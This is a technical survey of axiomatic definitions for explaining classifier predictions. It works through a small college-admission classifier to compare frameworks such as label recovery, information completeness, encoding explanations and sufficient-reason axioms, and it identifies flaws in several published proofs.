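# Formal axioms for explanations of a classifier's prediction

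## Explanation functions and axioms about them

An axiomatic theory of explanation states mathematically which properties an explanation of a classifier's prediction should have, then proves which explanations have them. A classifier is a function that gives every input one label, or class, from a finite list. For example, a bank may use one to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks. Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular input received its label. Over the past decade, researchers have written dozens of programs that report what in the input led to a given prediction. From 2017 onwards, several groups asked the more basic question of what such a program should output, however it computes it.

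### The admission classifier

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrated their theory with a classifier for college admission that is small enough to write out in full. It has four yes/no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has work experience (W) and has a high grade average (G). The classifier answers Admit exactly when

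E = 1 and (F = 0 or W = 1 or G = 1),

and Deny otherwise. Everyone needs the exam, in other words, and a first-time applicant also needs either work experience or good grades. Darwiche and Hirth derived the formula from a probabilistic model, a Bayesian network, by a procedure that preserves the model's output on every input. The formula therefore stands in for a classifier of a kind that people do use.

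An instance is one complete input, with a value for every feature. Four yes/no features give 16 instances. The classifier denies nine of them (the eight with E = 0, and the one with E = 1, F = 1, W = 0 and G = 0) and admits the other seven. A literal is one feature together with one value, such as W = 1. A partial assignment is a set of literals in which no feature occurs twice. There are 81 here, since each feature can be 0, 1 or absent. A prediction is an instance together with the label the classifier gave it.

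The running example is the applicant with E = 1, F = 1, W = 1, G = 0, who passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has worked, and has a low grade average. The classifier predicts Admit. Changing E alone or W alone would change the prediction to Deny, while changing F alone or G alone would not affect it.

### Three forms of explanation function

An explanation function takes a prediction and returns an explanation. The most general form comes from Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, who define it as a map g from pairs (x, y), an input and a label, to an explanation space, the set of objects the function can return. These may be images, sentences, lists or numbers. Wolf and colleagues regard an explanation as a blend of input and label. Their example is a photograph of broccoli with the explanation that the thing is green and has a flowering head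 and a thick stem. The explanation depends on the picture, which shows these features, and on the label, because broccoli is known for them. Ideally people can understand the objects in the explanation space, but Wolf and colleagues hold that understandability cannot be formalised, and they leave it out of their definition.

Researchers who work with logic narrow the explanation space to sets of literals. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026), the function takes a question, which consists of the features with their possible values, the classes, the classifier and one instance. It returns a set of partial assignments, each of which is one explanation. Such a function might return {E = 1, W = 1} when asked why the classifier admitted the applicant, since these two literals guarantee Admit whatever values the other features take. It might return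 {E = 0} and {W = 0} as two separate explanations when asked what would have changed the decision. Other work, such as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), keeps only the features and drops the values. This loses no information when an explanation consists of the applicant's own literals, because the instance already fixes their values.

The third form returns a list of numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction, measured against a baseline input that represents the absence of the features. For this the model has to output a number, so with a classifier one usually explains the score or probability of a single label. A simple rule, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the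 Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe as the basis of many methods, is to alter one feature and record the difference:

eⱼ = h(x) − h(x with feature j altered),

where h is the model. With Admit counted as 1 and Deny as 0, and each feature flipped in turn, the applicant's scores for E, F, W and G are (1, 0, 1, 0).

The vector and the set {E = 1, W = 1} carry different information. A second classifier could admit everyone with E = 1 and W = 1 except those with F = 0 and G = 1. Flipping the applicant's features one at a time would still give the vector (1, 0, 1, 0), but E = 1 and W = 1 would no longer guarantee admission, because changing F and G together would reverse the decision. A set of literals, in turn, cannot express that one feature matters twice as much as another.

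### The explanation, the function and the algorithm

Wolf and colleagues separate three things that are loosely called "explanations". The explanation proper is an object, such as the set {E = 1, W = 1} or a particular heat map. An explanation function assigns such an object to every prediction of one given model. In this report, an "explanation method" is an algorithm that takes a model and produces an explanation function. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and gradient maps, which recur most often in the literature, are all explanation methods.

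- LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates random variants of the instance, weights them by their closeness to it, and fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on them. When the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the feature scores.
- Anchors, by the same three authors, in *Anchors* (2018), searches for a short rule, in effect a set of literals, under which the classifier gives the same label with high probability.
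- SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature an importance value for the prediction, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.
- A gradient map consists of the derivatives of the predicted label's score with respect to each input feature, usually displayed as a heat map over the pixels of an image. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up such derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

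Axioms apply to explanation functions, so "LIME violates this axiom" is shorthand for a statement about the functions that LIME produces. Because LIME draws its variants at random, two runs on the same model can produce different functions. Wolf and colleagues define an explanation function for one fixed model, whereas Amgoud and Cooper make the classifier part of the question, so that a single function covers all classifiers. Fixing the classifier in Amgoud and Cooper's definition gives a function of the kind Wolf and colleagues define.

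### Explaining one prediction or a whole class

In the lecture slides *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (2021), Leila Amgoud distinguishes local explanation functions, which take an instance, from global ones, which take a class. The admitted applicant wants a local explanation of one decision, while an auditor may want a global explanation of what gets people admitted. Amgoud's example is a classifier that predicts whether someone will go hiking. "It predicts a hike whenever the person is on vacation" is a global explanation, and "it predicts no hike here because this person has a meeting" is a local one.

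For the class Admit, the minimal sets of literals that guarantee the label are {E = 1, F = 0}, {E = 1, W = 1} and {E = 1, G = 1}. Only {E = 1, W = 1} fits the applicant, who is applying for the first time and has low grades. For Deny, the minimal sets are {E = 0} and {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0}. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), Amgoud and Ben-Naim state their axioms for classes because they hold that explaining an instance generally means justifying its class. This works well for sets of literals, since one can keep the reasons for the class that the instance contains. It is harder to apply to feature scores, which depend on the particular input.

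### What an axiom is, and what one can prove from it

An axiom in this literature is a requirement on explanation functions, usually meant to hold for every model and every input. It need not be self-evident, and most authors speak of desirable properties. For example, the axiom that Amgoud and Ben-Naim call Success requires the function to return at least one explanation for every question. Showing that a function satisfies an axiom requires a proof, but a single counterexample, which can be as small as the admission classifier, is enough to show that it does not.

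Without axioms, the definitions exclude almost nothing. A function that returns the empty set for every question, and so never explains anything, still counts as an explanation function in Amgoud and Cooper's sense. It satisfies all nine of their axioms except Success, because the other eight only restrict the explanations that a function does return.

A characterisation theorem, also called a representation theorem, states that exactly one function, or one family of functions, satisfies a given set of axioms. Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore accept that function or family. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove such a theorem for the function that returns the minimal guaranteeing sets, and Lundberg and Lee use another to justify SHAP. An impossibility theorem states that no function satisfies all the axioms in a set. The proof often gives a small classifier for which the axioms imply contradictory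 answers. Amgoud and Cooper list seven such incompatible sets among their nine axioms, and all seven include Success. Someone designing a method must therefore choose which requirement to give up.

### Why researchers turned to axioms

One reason is that explanation methods contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven features to classify criminal defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend. For this model, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple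 defendants. On news text, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words at the same rank. On photographs divided into regions, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90.

Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they settle such conflicts. Of the 14 who had met them in their own work, half relied on rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the more recent paper, and about a third had no procedure. The samples are small, but most of the 14 had no principled test to apply. One possible reason is that, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, there is normally no correct answer to compare an explanation with. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of heat maps for image models, attributes this difficulty to the models themselves, since a network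 may rely on shortcuts that no human would think of, which makes a person's idea of the right explanation no guide to what the network did.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the world from the features the model uses, two standards of correctness that many evaluations conflate. An explanation of a bad model should be faithful to that model, even when it relies on the wrong features. Researchers can build artificial datasets in which they control what each feature contributes, but on natural data they have to remove a feature by replacing it with something else, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

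Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because none of the tests they could think of separated a fault in the explanation method from a fault in the model or a side effect of altering the data. The usual test alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures the drop in the model's confidence, but they objected that confidence may drop only because the altered picture looks unnatural. Another test checks whether the scores fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but in their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the leaf under the insect also contributed to the prediction.

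Even with complete knowledge of the model, a feature's score depends on which question we ask. The admission classifier is fully known, but there are two correct ways to calculate whether the applicant's low grade average counted against them. The first is to check whether flipping G alone changes the decision. It does not, so G gets a score of 0. The second is to check how learning that G = 0 changes the chance of admission when we know only that E = 1 and F = 1. The classifier admits three of the four applicants who fit that description, but only one of the two who also have G = 0. The low grades therefore lower the chance of admission from 3/4 to 1/2, which gives G a negative score.

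Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from cases like this that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is right before specifying which axioms a method should satisfy. They also value axioms because a proof that a method satisfies one holds for every dataset, while a benchmark score covers only the datasets tested. Stating the axioms makes the disagreement easier to discuss but doesn't end it, since somebody still has to argue for them.

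### Words with more than one meaning

The axiomatic papers are hard to compare because they use terms inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed mathematical definitions of explanation properties and found the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity. The most confusing terms here are "validity", "completeness" and "consistency". The last column of the table gives the wording used from here on.

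| Word | Used by | Meaning | Wording from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Wolf and colleagues | The predicted label can be read off the explanation | Label recovery |
| Validity | Amgoud and Cooper | Making the change that the explanation describes alters the class | Weak, strong or sceptical validity, always with the adjective |
| Completeness | Wolf and colleagues | Nothing independent of the explanation still predicts the label | Information completeness |
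| Completeness | Amgoud and Ben-Naim | Every literal shared by all instances of a class appears in some reason for it | Completeness for core literals |
| Completeness | Sundararajan and colleagues | The scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline | Sum rule |
| Consistency | Wolf and colleagues | Inputs with similar explanations have similar internal states in the model | Consistent representation |
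| Consistency | Amgoud and Ben-Naim | A set of literals gives no feature two values | Consistent set |

The sum rule is also called "efficiency" or "local accuracy". This report calls a set of literals that guarantees the predicted class a sufficient reason. Other authors call it an "abductive explanation", or a "prime implicant" when no literal can be dropped. Amgoud uses "representativity" in the 2021 slides for what this report calls label recovery, but in the 2022 paper with Ben-Naim it means that every instance of a class contains at least one of the reasons given for that class.

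## Validity and completeness as information about the predicted label

Wolf and colleagues judge an explanation by what someone could infer from it about the prediction. Their two main properties are label recovery, which they call validity, and information completeness, which they call completeness.

Their explanation function g takes both the input x and the predicted label h(x). But for a fixed classifier, x determines h(x), so g(x, h(x)) depends on x alone. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, make the same observation about feature scores computed for the predicted class. The two-argument form therefore excludes no function of x, and only the further properties can separate good explanation functions from bad ones.

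### The two definitions

An explanation function g is ε₀-valid if there is a decoder t, a function from explanations to labels, with

E[ℓ(t(g(x, h(x))), h(x))] ≤ ε₀.

Here E is the average over inputs x drawn from some distribution, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the left side is the decoder's error rate. The decoder can be any function, however complicated.

Suppose the 16 possible applicants to the college are equally likely, and an explanation function returns only the exam result. A decoder that outputs Admit for E = 1 and Deny for E = 0 is wrong for only one of them, the first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither work experience nor good grades. The function therefore has label recovery with ε₀ = 1/16.

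The other definition uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(A) measures uncertainty about A in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for something already known. The mutual information I(A; B) is how many bits of uncertainty about A are removed by learning B. It is 0 when A and B are independent. The admission label has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and learning the exam result removes 0.72 bits of it.

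An explanation function is (ε, α)-complete if every function ḡ of the input with I(g(x, h(x)); ḡ(x)) ≤ ε, and every decoder s, satisfy

E[ℓ(s(ḡ(x)), h(x))] ≥ α.

Anyone who knows only things almost unrelated to the explanation will guess the label wrongly at a rate of at least α. A larger α makes this property stronger.

The function that returns only the exam result does as well as possible by this measure. The other three features are independent of the exam result, and someone who knew all three would still misjudge seven of the 16 applicants, as many as someone who always guesses Deny. No other function independent of E does better, so α = 7/16. Yet the explanation omits work experience, even though the classifier would have refused our applicant without it. This can happen because the definition is based on the number of errors, and a feature that matters only in combination with the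 exam result may not reduce errors by itself.

### Explanations and the layers of a network

Wolf and colleagues also relate explanations to the internal states of a model. A neural network computes its output in layers, and a representation f(x) is the list of numbers that some layer produces for the input x. The representation f is β(ε)-consistent with g if, for every ε > 0 and every two inputs x₁ and x₂,

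|g(x₁, h(x₁)) − g(x₂, h(x₂))| ≤ ε implies |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ β(ε),

so that similar explanations indicate similar internal states. It is γ(ε)-explainable if the implication runs the other way:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ε implies |g(x₁, h(x₁)) − g(x₂, h(x₂))| ≤ γ(ε).

A representation with both properties is equivalent to g. The definitions don't require β and γ to be small. If β is a large enough constant, any representation with bounded values is consistent with every explanation function, so the terms are meaningful only when the bounds are tight.

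The admission classifier can be written as a network with two layers. The first computes E and a value Q, which is 1 if F = 0 or W = 1 or G = 1, and the second outputs Admit when both are 1. Suppose the explanation function returns one sufficient reason per applicant, and always {E = 0} for those who failed the exam. Two applicants who failed can then have the same explanation but different values of Q. The first layer is therefore not usefully consistent with this function, but the output is, since both applicants get Deny. Two applicants who passed, one admitted for work experience and the other for grades, have the same E and Q but different explanations, {E = 1, W = 1} and {E = 1, G = 1}. The first layer is therefore not usefully explainable, although the input is, because the same input always gets the same explanation.

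Two theorems make this pattern general: consistency passes to later layers, and explainability to earlier ones. Both assume that the layers are Lipschitz, meaning that layer r never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor l_r. If layer i is β(ε)-consistent with g, then a later layer j is consistent with the bound

β(ε) · l_{i+1} · … · l_j.

If layer i is γ(ε)-explainable, then an earlier layer j is explainable with the bound

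γ(ε · l_{j+1} · … · l_i).

The proofs multiply the stretching factors one layer at a time. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a desirable link between an explanation and one layer cannot be specific to that layer. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since ten layers that each double distances multiply the bound by 1,024. The final step of a classifier, choosing the label with the highest score, is not Lipschitz because two almost identical inputs can lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The first theorem therefore applies to an ordinary classifier's scores but not to its label.

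### The gradient as an explanation

A third theorem concerns gradient maps. The network computes a last hidden layer p(x), gives class i the score mᵢ · p(x) for a fixed weight vector mᵢ, and predicts the class with the highest score. According to the theorem, a hidden layer f is explainable with respect to the gradient of the winning score only to second order. This means that if f(x₁) and f(x₂) differ by at most ε₀, and the derivatives of f at the two inputs differ by at most ε₁, then the gradient maps at those inputs differ by at most a constant times ε₀ + ε₁.

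The extra condition comes from the chain rule, which makes the gradient a product of two derivatives, one for the layers after f and one for the layers up to f. Similar states keep the first factor similar, but they do not constrain how steeply f changes with the input. The theorem also requires derivatives that change smoothly, which excludes networks built from rectified linear units, whose slope jumps at zero.

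The proof has a gap near decision boundaries because it assumes that the winning score always leads by a fixed margin, which does not follow from the stated conditions. Let the input be a single number x, let f(x) = p(x) = (1, x), and let the weight vectors be (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that the two scores are x and −x. This example satisfies all the conditions. The inputs 0.001 and −0.001 produce nearly the same hidden state and exactly the same derivative of f, but the gradient explanation flips from 1 to −1. Adding the margin as an assumption makes the theorem correct.

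### Label recovery implies information completeness

The framework's central result is that, for two classes, an ε₀-valid explanation function with ε₀ < 1/2 is also (ε, α)-complete, for an α that depends on ε, ε₀ and the balance of the labels. Intuitively, two things that both reveal the label cannot be independent of each other.

1. If ḡ shares at most ε bits with the explanation, it shares at most ε bits with the label that the decoder extracts from the explanation, because processing cannot create information.
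2. The decoded label differs from the predicted one at a rate of at most ε₀. Replacing one by the other changes the mutual information by at most 2√ε₀, so ḡ shares at most ε + 2√ε₀ bits with the prediction.
3. Guessing the prediction from ḡ with an error rate below α would take more than (1 − α)H − 2√α bits, where H is the entropy of the predicted label.

A contradiction follows when the amount in step 3 equals the amount in step 2, that is, when

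(1 − α)H − 2√α = ε + 2√ε₀.

This is a quadratic equation in √α, and its solution is

√α = [√(1 + H(H − ε − 2√ε₀)) − 1] / H.

Wolf and colleagues set α equal to the right-hand side without squaring it, and their conference version has the same formula. With equally frequent labels (H = 1) and both tolerances at 0.01, the printed formula gives α = 0.338, but the proof supports only its square, 0.114.

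The implication still holds, because a more direct argument gives a better constant. A guess that shares at most 0.01 bits with a nearly balanced decoded label must disagree with it at least 44% of the time. The decoded label differs from the prediction in at most 1% of cases, so the guess is wrong about the prediction at least 43% of the time. The printed 0.338 is therefore also true in this case, though not for the reason given.

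The converse fails. Consider only the four applicants who passed the exam and are applying for the first time, again equally likely. The classifier admits the three with W = 1 or G = 1. A function that returns only W is information complete with α = 1/4, the highest value possible here, because nothing independent of W predicts the label better than always guessing Admit. But W does not improve on that guess either, since someone who knows only W is also wrong about one applicant in four.

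### Intersections and unions

Two explanation functions intersect if the first carries the same information as a pair (e₁, u) and the second the same information as a pair (e₂, u), where e₁ is almost independent of the second function and e₂ is almost independent of the first. The shared part u is their intersection, and the triple (e₁, u, e₂) is their union. Some functions have no intersection even though they are correlated. For example, the answers to "Does the applicant have work experience?" and "Does the applicant have work experience or good grades?" are correlated but have no common part to split off. Wolf and colleagues imagine an algorithm that builds complex explanations from elementary ones in this way, and leave its usefulness to future research.

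Unions behave as expected. If either function has label recovery or information completeness, the union has it too, since it contains everything in that function. For intersections, Wolf and colleagues state that if g₁ has label recovery with error ε₀ and g₂ is (ε, α)-complete, then u has label recovery with an error of at most

1 − 2^(−ε₀ − 2√ε₀ − H) / (1 − α).

With balanced labels, tolerances of 0.01 and the α of 0.114 from the previous proof, this bound is about 0.51, no better than tossing a coin. The improved α of 0.43 would lower it to about 0.24.

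One step of the theorem's proof is wrong, so a better α does not fix it. The step assumes that u carries no more information about the label given e₁ than it does alone. The four first-time applicants who passed the exam are a counterexample. Let g₁ return both W and G, and let g₂ return W, so that their intersection is W. W provides 0.31 bits about the label on its own, but 0.5 bits given G. g₁ recovers the label perfectly, and g₂ is complete with α = 1/4. As ε₀ goes to zero, the theorem's bound falls to 0.240, but the best guess from W has an error rate of 0.25. The violation is small, but the theorem as stated is false. Such a calculus of explanations would have to handle features that determine a label jointly, as W and G do here.

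### Returning the label, or returning everything

The definitions also admit functions that nobody would accept as explanations. Let g(x, y) = y, so that the answer to "Why was I admitted?" is "You were admitted." The decoder copies the label, so g has perfect label recovery and, by the theorem above, is information complete.

The explanation g(x, y) = (x, y), at the other extreme, returns the whole application together with the decision. Label recovery is again perfect, and information completeness also holds, because only nearly constant functions can be nearly independent of the entire input. Both properties still hold without the label, because the decoder t can be the classifier itself. An encrypted copy of the input would also satisfy them, since they depend only on how much information the explanation contains, and encryption with a known key preserves that information.

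The properties that concern layers work somewhat better. Copying the label is not usefully consistent with the first layer of the admission network, because three different states (E, Q) all lead to Deny. Giving the whole input does not make that layer usefully explainable, because seven different applicants share the state E = Q = 1. Requiring equivalence with a chosen hidden layer would therefore exclude both of these explanations. But a function that printed the layer's activations would still pass, and for a large network its output would be a list of thousands of numbers.

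Requiring that people can understand the elements of the explanation space would exclude all these functions, but Wolf and colleagues left this condition out as impossible to formalise. One could also limit the decoder, for instance by replacing it with a person.

### Trojan explanations

Trained systems do something close to label-copying. Many methods for explaining text classifiers consist of two networks: a selector marks some words of the text, and a predictor sees only those words and predicts the label. Researchers commonly call the marked words a faithful explanation because they are provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, objected that the selector may determine the label itself and encode it in the pattern of marks, for example by marking the beginning of the text for one class and the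 end for the other. The predictor can then get the label from the positions of the marks alone.

They call an explanation a Trojan if it carries information in a way its user would not expect. Besides the pattern of marks, they describe arbitrary codes, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, and default classes, which an explanation indicates by showing no evidence for the other classes.

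To test whether this can happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a system's decisions from the positions of its marks, without any words. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, the network was 69% accurate for a system whose selector and predictor had trained together and 54% accurate for FRESH, which trains them one after the other. On news articles in four categories, the figures were 41% and 35% respectively, against 25% for guessing. Counts of punctuation and capital letters in the marked text, together with its length, also predicted the decisions better than the same counts from the full text did. These results don't prove that the predictors used such signals, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Marks could fall in different places for different classes for other reasons, for example if reviewers put praise and complaints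 in different parts of a review.

Their definition covers every kind of smuggling, but it depends on what the user expects. Jacovi and Goldberg see no way to list all the possible codes, and they could not name a formal property that makes Trojans undesirable. They proposed changing the procedure instead. The model first predicts a label from the full text, a selector then picks words as evidence for that prediction, and a last step verifies the evidence. This makes the role of the selected words clear to the reader, but it does not provide a condition on explanation functions that closes the gap Wolf and colleagues left.

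### Labels encoded in the choice of features

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Neil Jethani and co-workers traced the problem to training the selector and predictor together. This training rewards accurate predictions from few features, which the two networks can achieve through a private code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath recount in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024) that, on images of handwritten digits, some of these systems select a single black background pixel whose position reveals the digit more than 90% of the time. Jethani and co-workers' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor first, on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, so that it cannot learn a code with the selector.

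Puli and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. In their setting, an explanation consists of a selection v of features and the values a of those features. Let E_v be 1 if the function selected exactly v for the input and 0 otherwise. The function is encoding if, for a set of explanations (v, a) that occurs with positive probability,

the label y and E_v are dependent, given that the features in v have the values a.

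In other words, the function's selection of these features gives information about the label that their values do not. This requires that the values alone do not determine whether the function selects v, and that the label's probabilities depend on whether it does.

Suppose an explanation function for the admission classifier shows admitted applicants their first-time status F and denied applicants their grades G. The classifier admits 3/8 of all applicants with F = 1, but it admits every applicant to whom the function shows F = 1, so the function is encoding. It has perfect label recovery in Wolf and colleagues' sense, because their decoder may use the choice of features as well as the values. The definition of encoding compares that decoder with one that sees only the values.

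A subtler case arises when one feature determines which other feature matters. Puli and colleagues use three fair coins a, b and c. The label copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, but takes the opposite value one time in ten. An explanation that shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 always shows the relevant coin, but never shows c, which makes that coin relevant. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should put the probability of label 1 at 0.7. If they also know that the explanation selected a, they can infer that c = 1, and the probability rises to 0.9. In a clinical version, patients with chest pain are tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Heart imaging is the informative test if troponin is abnormal, whereas a chest X-ray may be more informative if it is normal. An explanation that shows one of these images without the troponin value encodes information about the label in its choice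 of image.

Language models do this too. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives in place or swapped them. They asked for the sentiment and all the words the model had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 picked the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

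### Scores that penalise encoding

A definition is more useful if one can rank explanations by it. Puli and colleagues say that a score weakly detects encoding if the explanations with the best possible score never encode, and strongly detects it if every explanation that does not encode scores higher than every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X, an existing score that averages the log-probability of the label given only the selected values, detects encoding weakly but not strongly. In the coin example with one coin allowed, showing the relevant coin encodes but scores −0.44, which is higher than the −0.69 for always showing c, which does not encode.

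Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, is EVAL-X minus a penalty equal to a weight times the average mutual information between E_v and the label, given the selected values. This information is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. For the relevant coin it is about 0.10, and the weight of 20 that they use lowers its score to about −2.5. Their theorem guarantees a sufficient weight for each encoding explanation, but that weight grows as the encoding gets fainter, so a fixed weight can miss faint cases. Another drawback is that always showing c, which by itself carries no information about the label, now scores higher than showing the coin that the label copies.

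In this setting, an explanation cannot simply copy the label because it can contain only features of the input, and a function that signals the label through its choice of features is encoding. The opposite extreme, a function that always selects every feature, is still allowed because it never encodes and reaches the highest possible EVAL-X score. Limiting the number of features would exclude it, but the explanation with the best EVAL-X score under that limit may encode, as the coin example shows. When Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to a single feature in a simulation, it left out the controlling feature on at least 80% of inputs. In an image task where it could select one of four patches, it left out the controlling feature on every input.

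Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, nevertheless list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage. They use "leakage" to mean a code that the predictor learns from the pattern of blanked features. In their example, a café's profit depends on hot drinks on cool days and mostly on iced drinks on warm ones. If the selector and predictor train together, the selector can blank the temperature to zero on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". Temperature then never counts as important on those days. A predictor trained beforehand on random gaps cannot learn this code, but a selector limited to one feature can still leave out the temperature. Hide&Seek, their own method, fills the gaps with random draws instead of zeros. They argue that leakage is impossible if the altered input has the same distribution as real inputs, which would require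 drawing the missing values from their distribution given the selected ones. In practice they draw each feature separately, which is much easier to compute, and report no leakage in their experiments.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also describes two methods that try to fool a detector by deliberately putting the label into the selected words. One picks words that are statistically typical of the desired label. On film reviews, ten such words reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, which was above the cutoff, so the test did not flag them as encoding. The theorem on weak detection does not rule this out, because it covers only explanations with the optimal score, and these only had to pass the cutoff.

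Puli and colleagues' definition applies to functions that receive the input but not the observed label. Jethani and colleagues studied methods that compute scores for a particular class, such as LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If that class is the true outcome, the highest-scoring features can predict the outcome better than all the features together, because the method gives low scores to evidence against that class. In their example, a discharge note implies a 55% chance that a patient returns to hospital, but leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%. If the class is the predicted one, the explanation is a function of the input alone and cannot predict the outcome better than the full input on average, but for individual patients it can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. They propose choosing features that keep the probabilities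 of all the labels close to what the full input implies instead.

These definitions all concern selections or scores of input features. Puli and colleagues leave free-text explanations, which can state or paraphrase the label, to future work. A function that selects features never encodes if it returns only sufficient reasons, meaning feature values that guarantee the label, as E = 1 and W = 1 guarantee Admit. Once we know those values, the label is certain, so knowing which features were selected adds no information about it. The whole input is also a sufficient reason, but one can exclude it by requiring that no literal in the explanation is superfluous.

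## Axioms for reasons that guarantee a prediction

Sufficient reasons can be defined directly, as sets of literals that guarantee a label, or derived from axioms stated without reference to a guarantee, as Amgoud and Ben-Naim do. Given a classifier h and a class c, their explanation functions return a set R(c) of reasons for c, each of which is a set of literals. They use only literals because people find these easy to interpret. Here, a reason "fits" an instance if the instance contains all of its literals, so {E = 1, W = 1} fits everyone who passed the exam and has worked. Amgoud and Ben-Naim assume that every class has at least one instance and that every combination of feature values can occur.

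### The ten axioms

Four of the ten axioms are enough to derive the main results.

- Feasibility: every reason for a class fits at least one instance of that class. For every L in R(c), there is an x with h(x) = c and L ⊆ x.
- Representativity: every instance of a class has a reason that fits it. For every x with h(x) = c, there is an L in R(c) with L ⊆ x.
- Coherence: reasons for two different classes never fit the same instance. For c ≠ c′, L in R(c) and L′ in R(c′), the union L ∪ L′ gives some feature two values.
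- Irreducibility: no reason contains a superfluous literal. For every L in R(c) and every literal l in L, there is an x with h(x) ≠ c and L \ {l} ⊆ x.

*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) illustrates what goes wrong without Coherence. A bank turns down Clive's loan application and tells him that the reasons are his age range, 30–45, and his income range, 50,000–70,000. The bank approved his friend Bessie's loan for the same reasons. Both explanations leave out whatever led the bank to decide differently.

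The other six axioms need two further terms. A literal is relevant to a class if some instance of the class contains it and would leave the class if only that feature changed. A literal is core to a class if every instance of the class contains it. For Admit, E = 1 is core, while F = 0, W = 1 and G = 1 are relevant but not core. F = 1 is not relevant to Admit, because no admitted first-time applicant would be denied if F changed to 0. Deny has four relevant literals (E = 0, F = 1, W = 0 and G = 0) and no core ones.

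- Success: the function returns at least one reason for every class.
- Explainability: no reason is the empty set.
- Relevance: reasons contain only relevant literals.
- Coreness: reasons contain only core literals.
- Exhaustivity: every relevant literal appears in some reason.
- Completeness for core literals: every core literal appears in some reason.

Coreness conflicts with Exhaustivity. Good grades are relevant to Admit, so Exhaustivity requires G = 1 to appear in some reason, but Coreness forbids it because the college also admits people with low grades. Coreness is also incompatible with Success and Explainability together. Since Deny has no core literals, the only reason Coreness allows for it is the empty set. Explainability rules out the empty set, and returning no reason at all violates Success.

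The nine axioms other than Coreness are compatible. Functions that satisfy Coreness but not Exhaustivity return necessary reasons, such as {E = 1} for Admit.

### Why three axioms make every reason sufficient

Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence each look weaker than a guarantee, but together they force every reason to be sufficient. The proof is short.

1. Suppose that L is a reason for Admit and fits an applicant x whom the classifier denies.
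2. By Representativity for the class Deny, some reason L′ for Deny also fits x.
3. Since x contains both L and L′, their union gives no feature two values, which contradicts Coherence.

L therefore fits only admitted applicants. Feasibility also requires that L fit at least one applicant. Without this axiom, the function could also return {E = 0, E = 1}, which fits no applicant and so can never conflict with another reason.

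The proof uses reasons for Deny to draw a conclusion about reasons for Admit. Passing the exam doesn't guarantee admission, but a function that returned {E = 1} for Admit and no reasons for Deny would still satisfy Coherence, because it would give no reasons for Deny that could conflict with {E = 1}.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim call a function a sufficiency explainer if it returns only sufficient reasons and, for each instance of the class, at least one that fits it. By their first characterisation theorem, these are exactly the functions that satisfy the three axioms. The proof above gives one direction. For the other, suppose that a sufficient reason for Admit and one for Deny did not contradict each other. Combining them and filling in the remaining features arbitrarily would then give an applicant who must receive both labels, which is impossible. This step assumes that every combination of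 values can occur.

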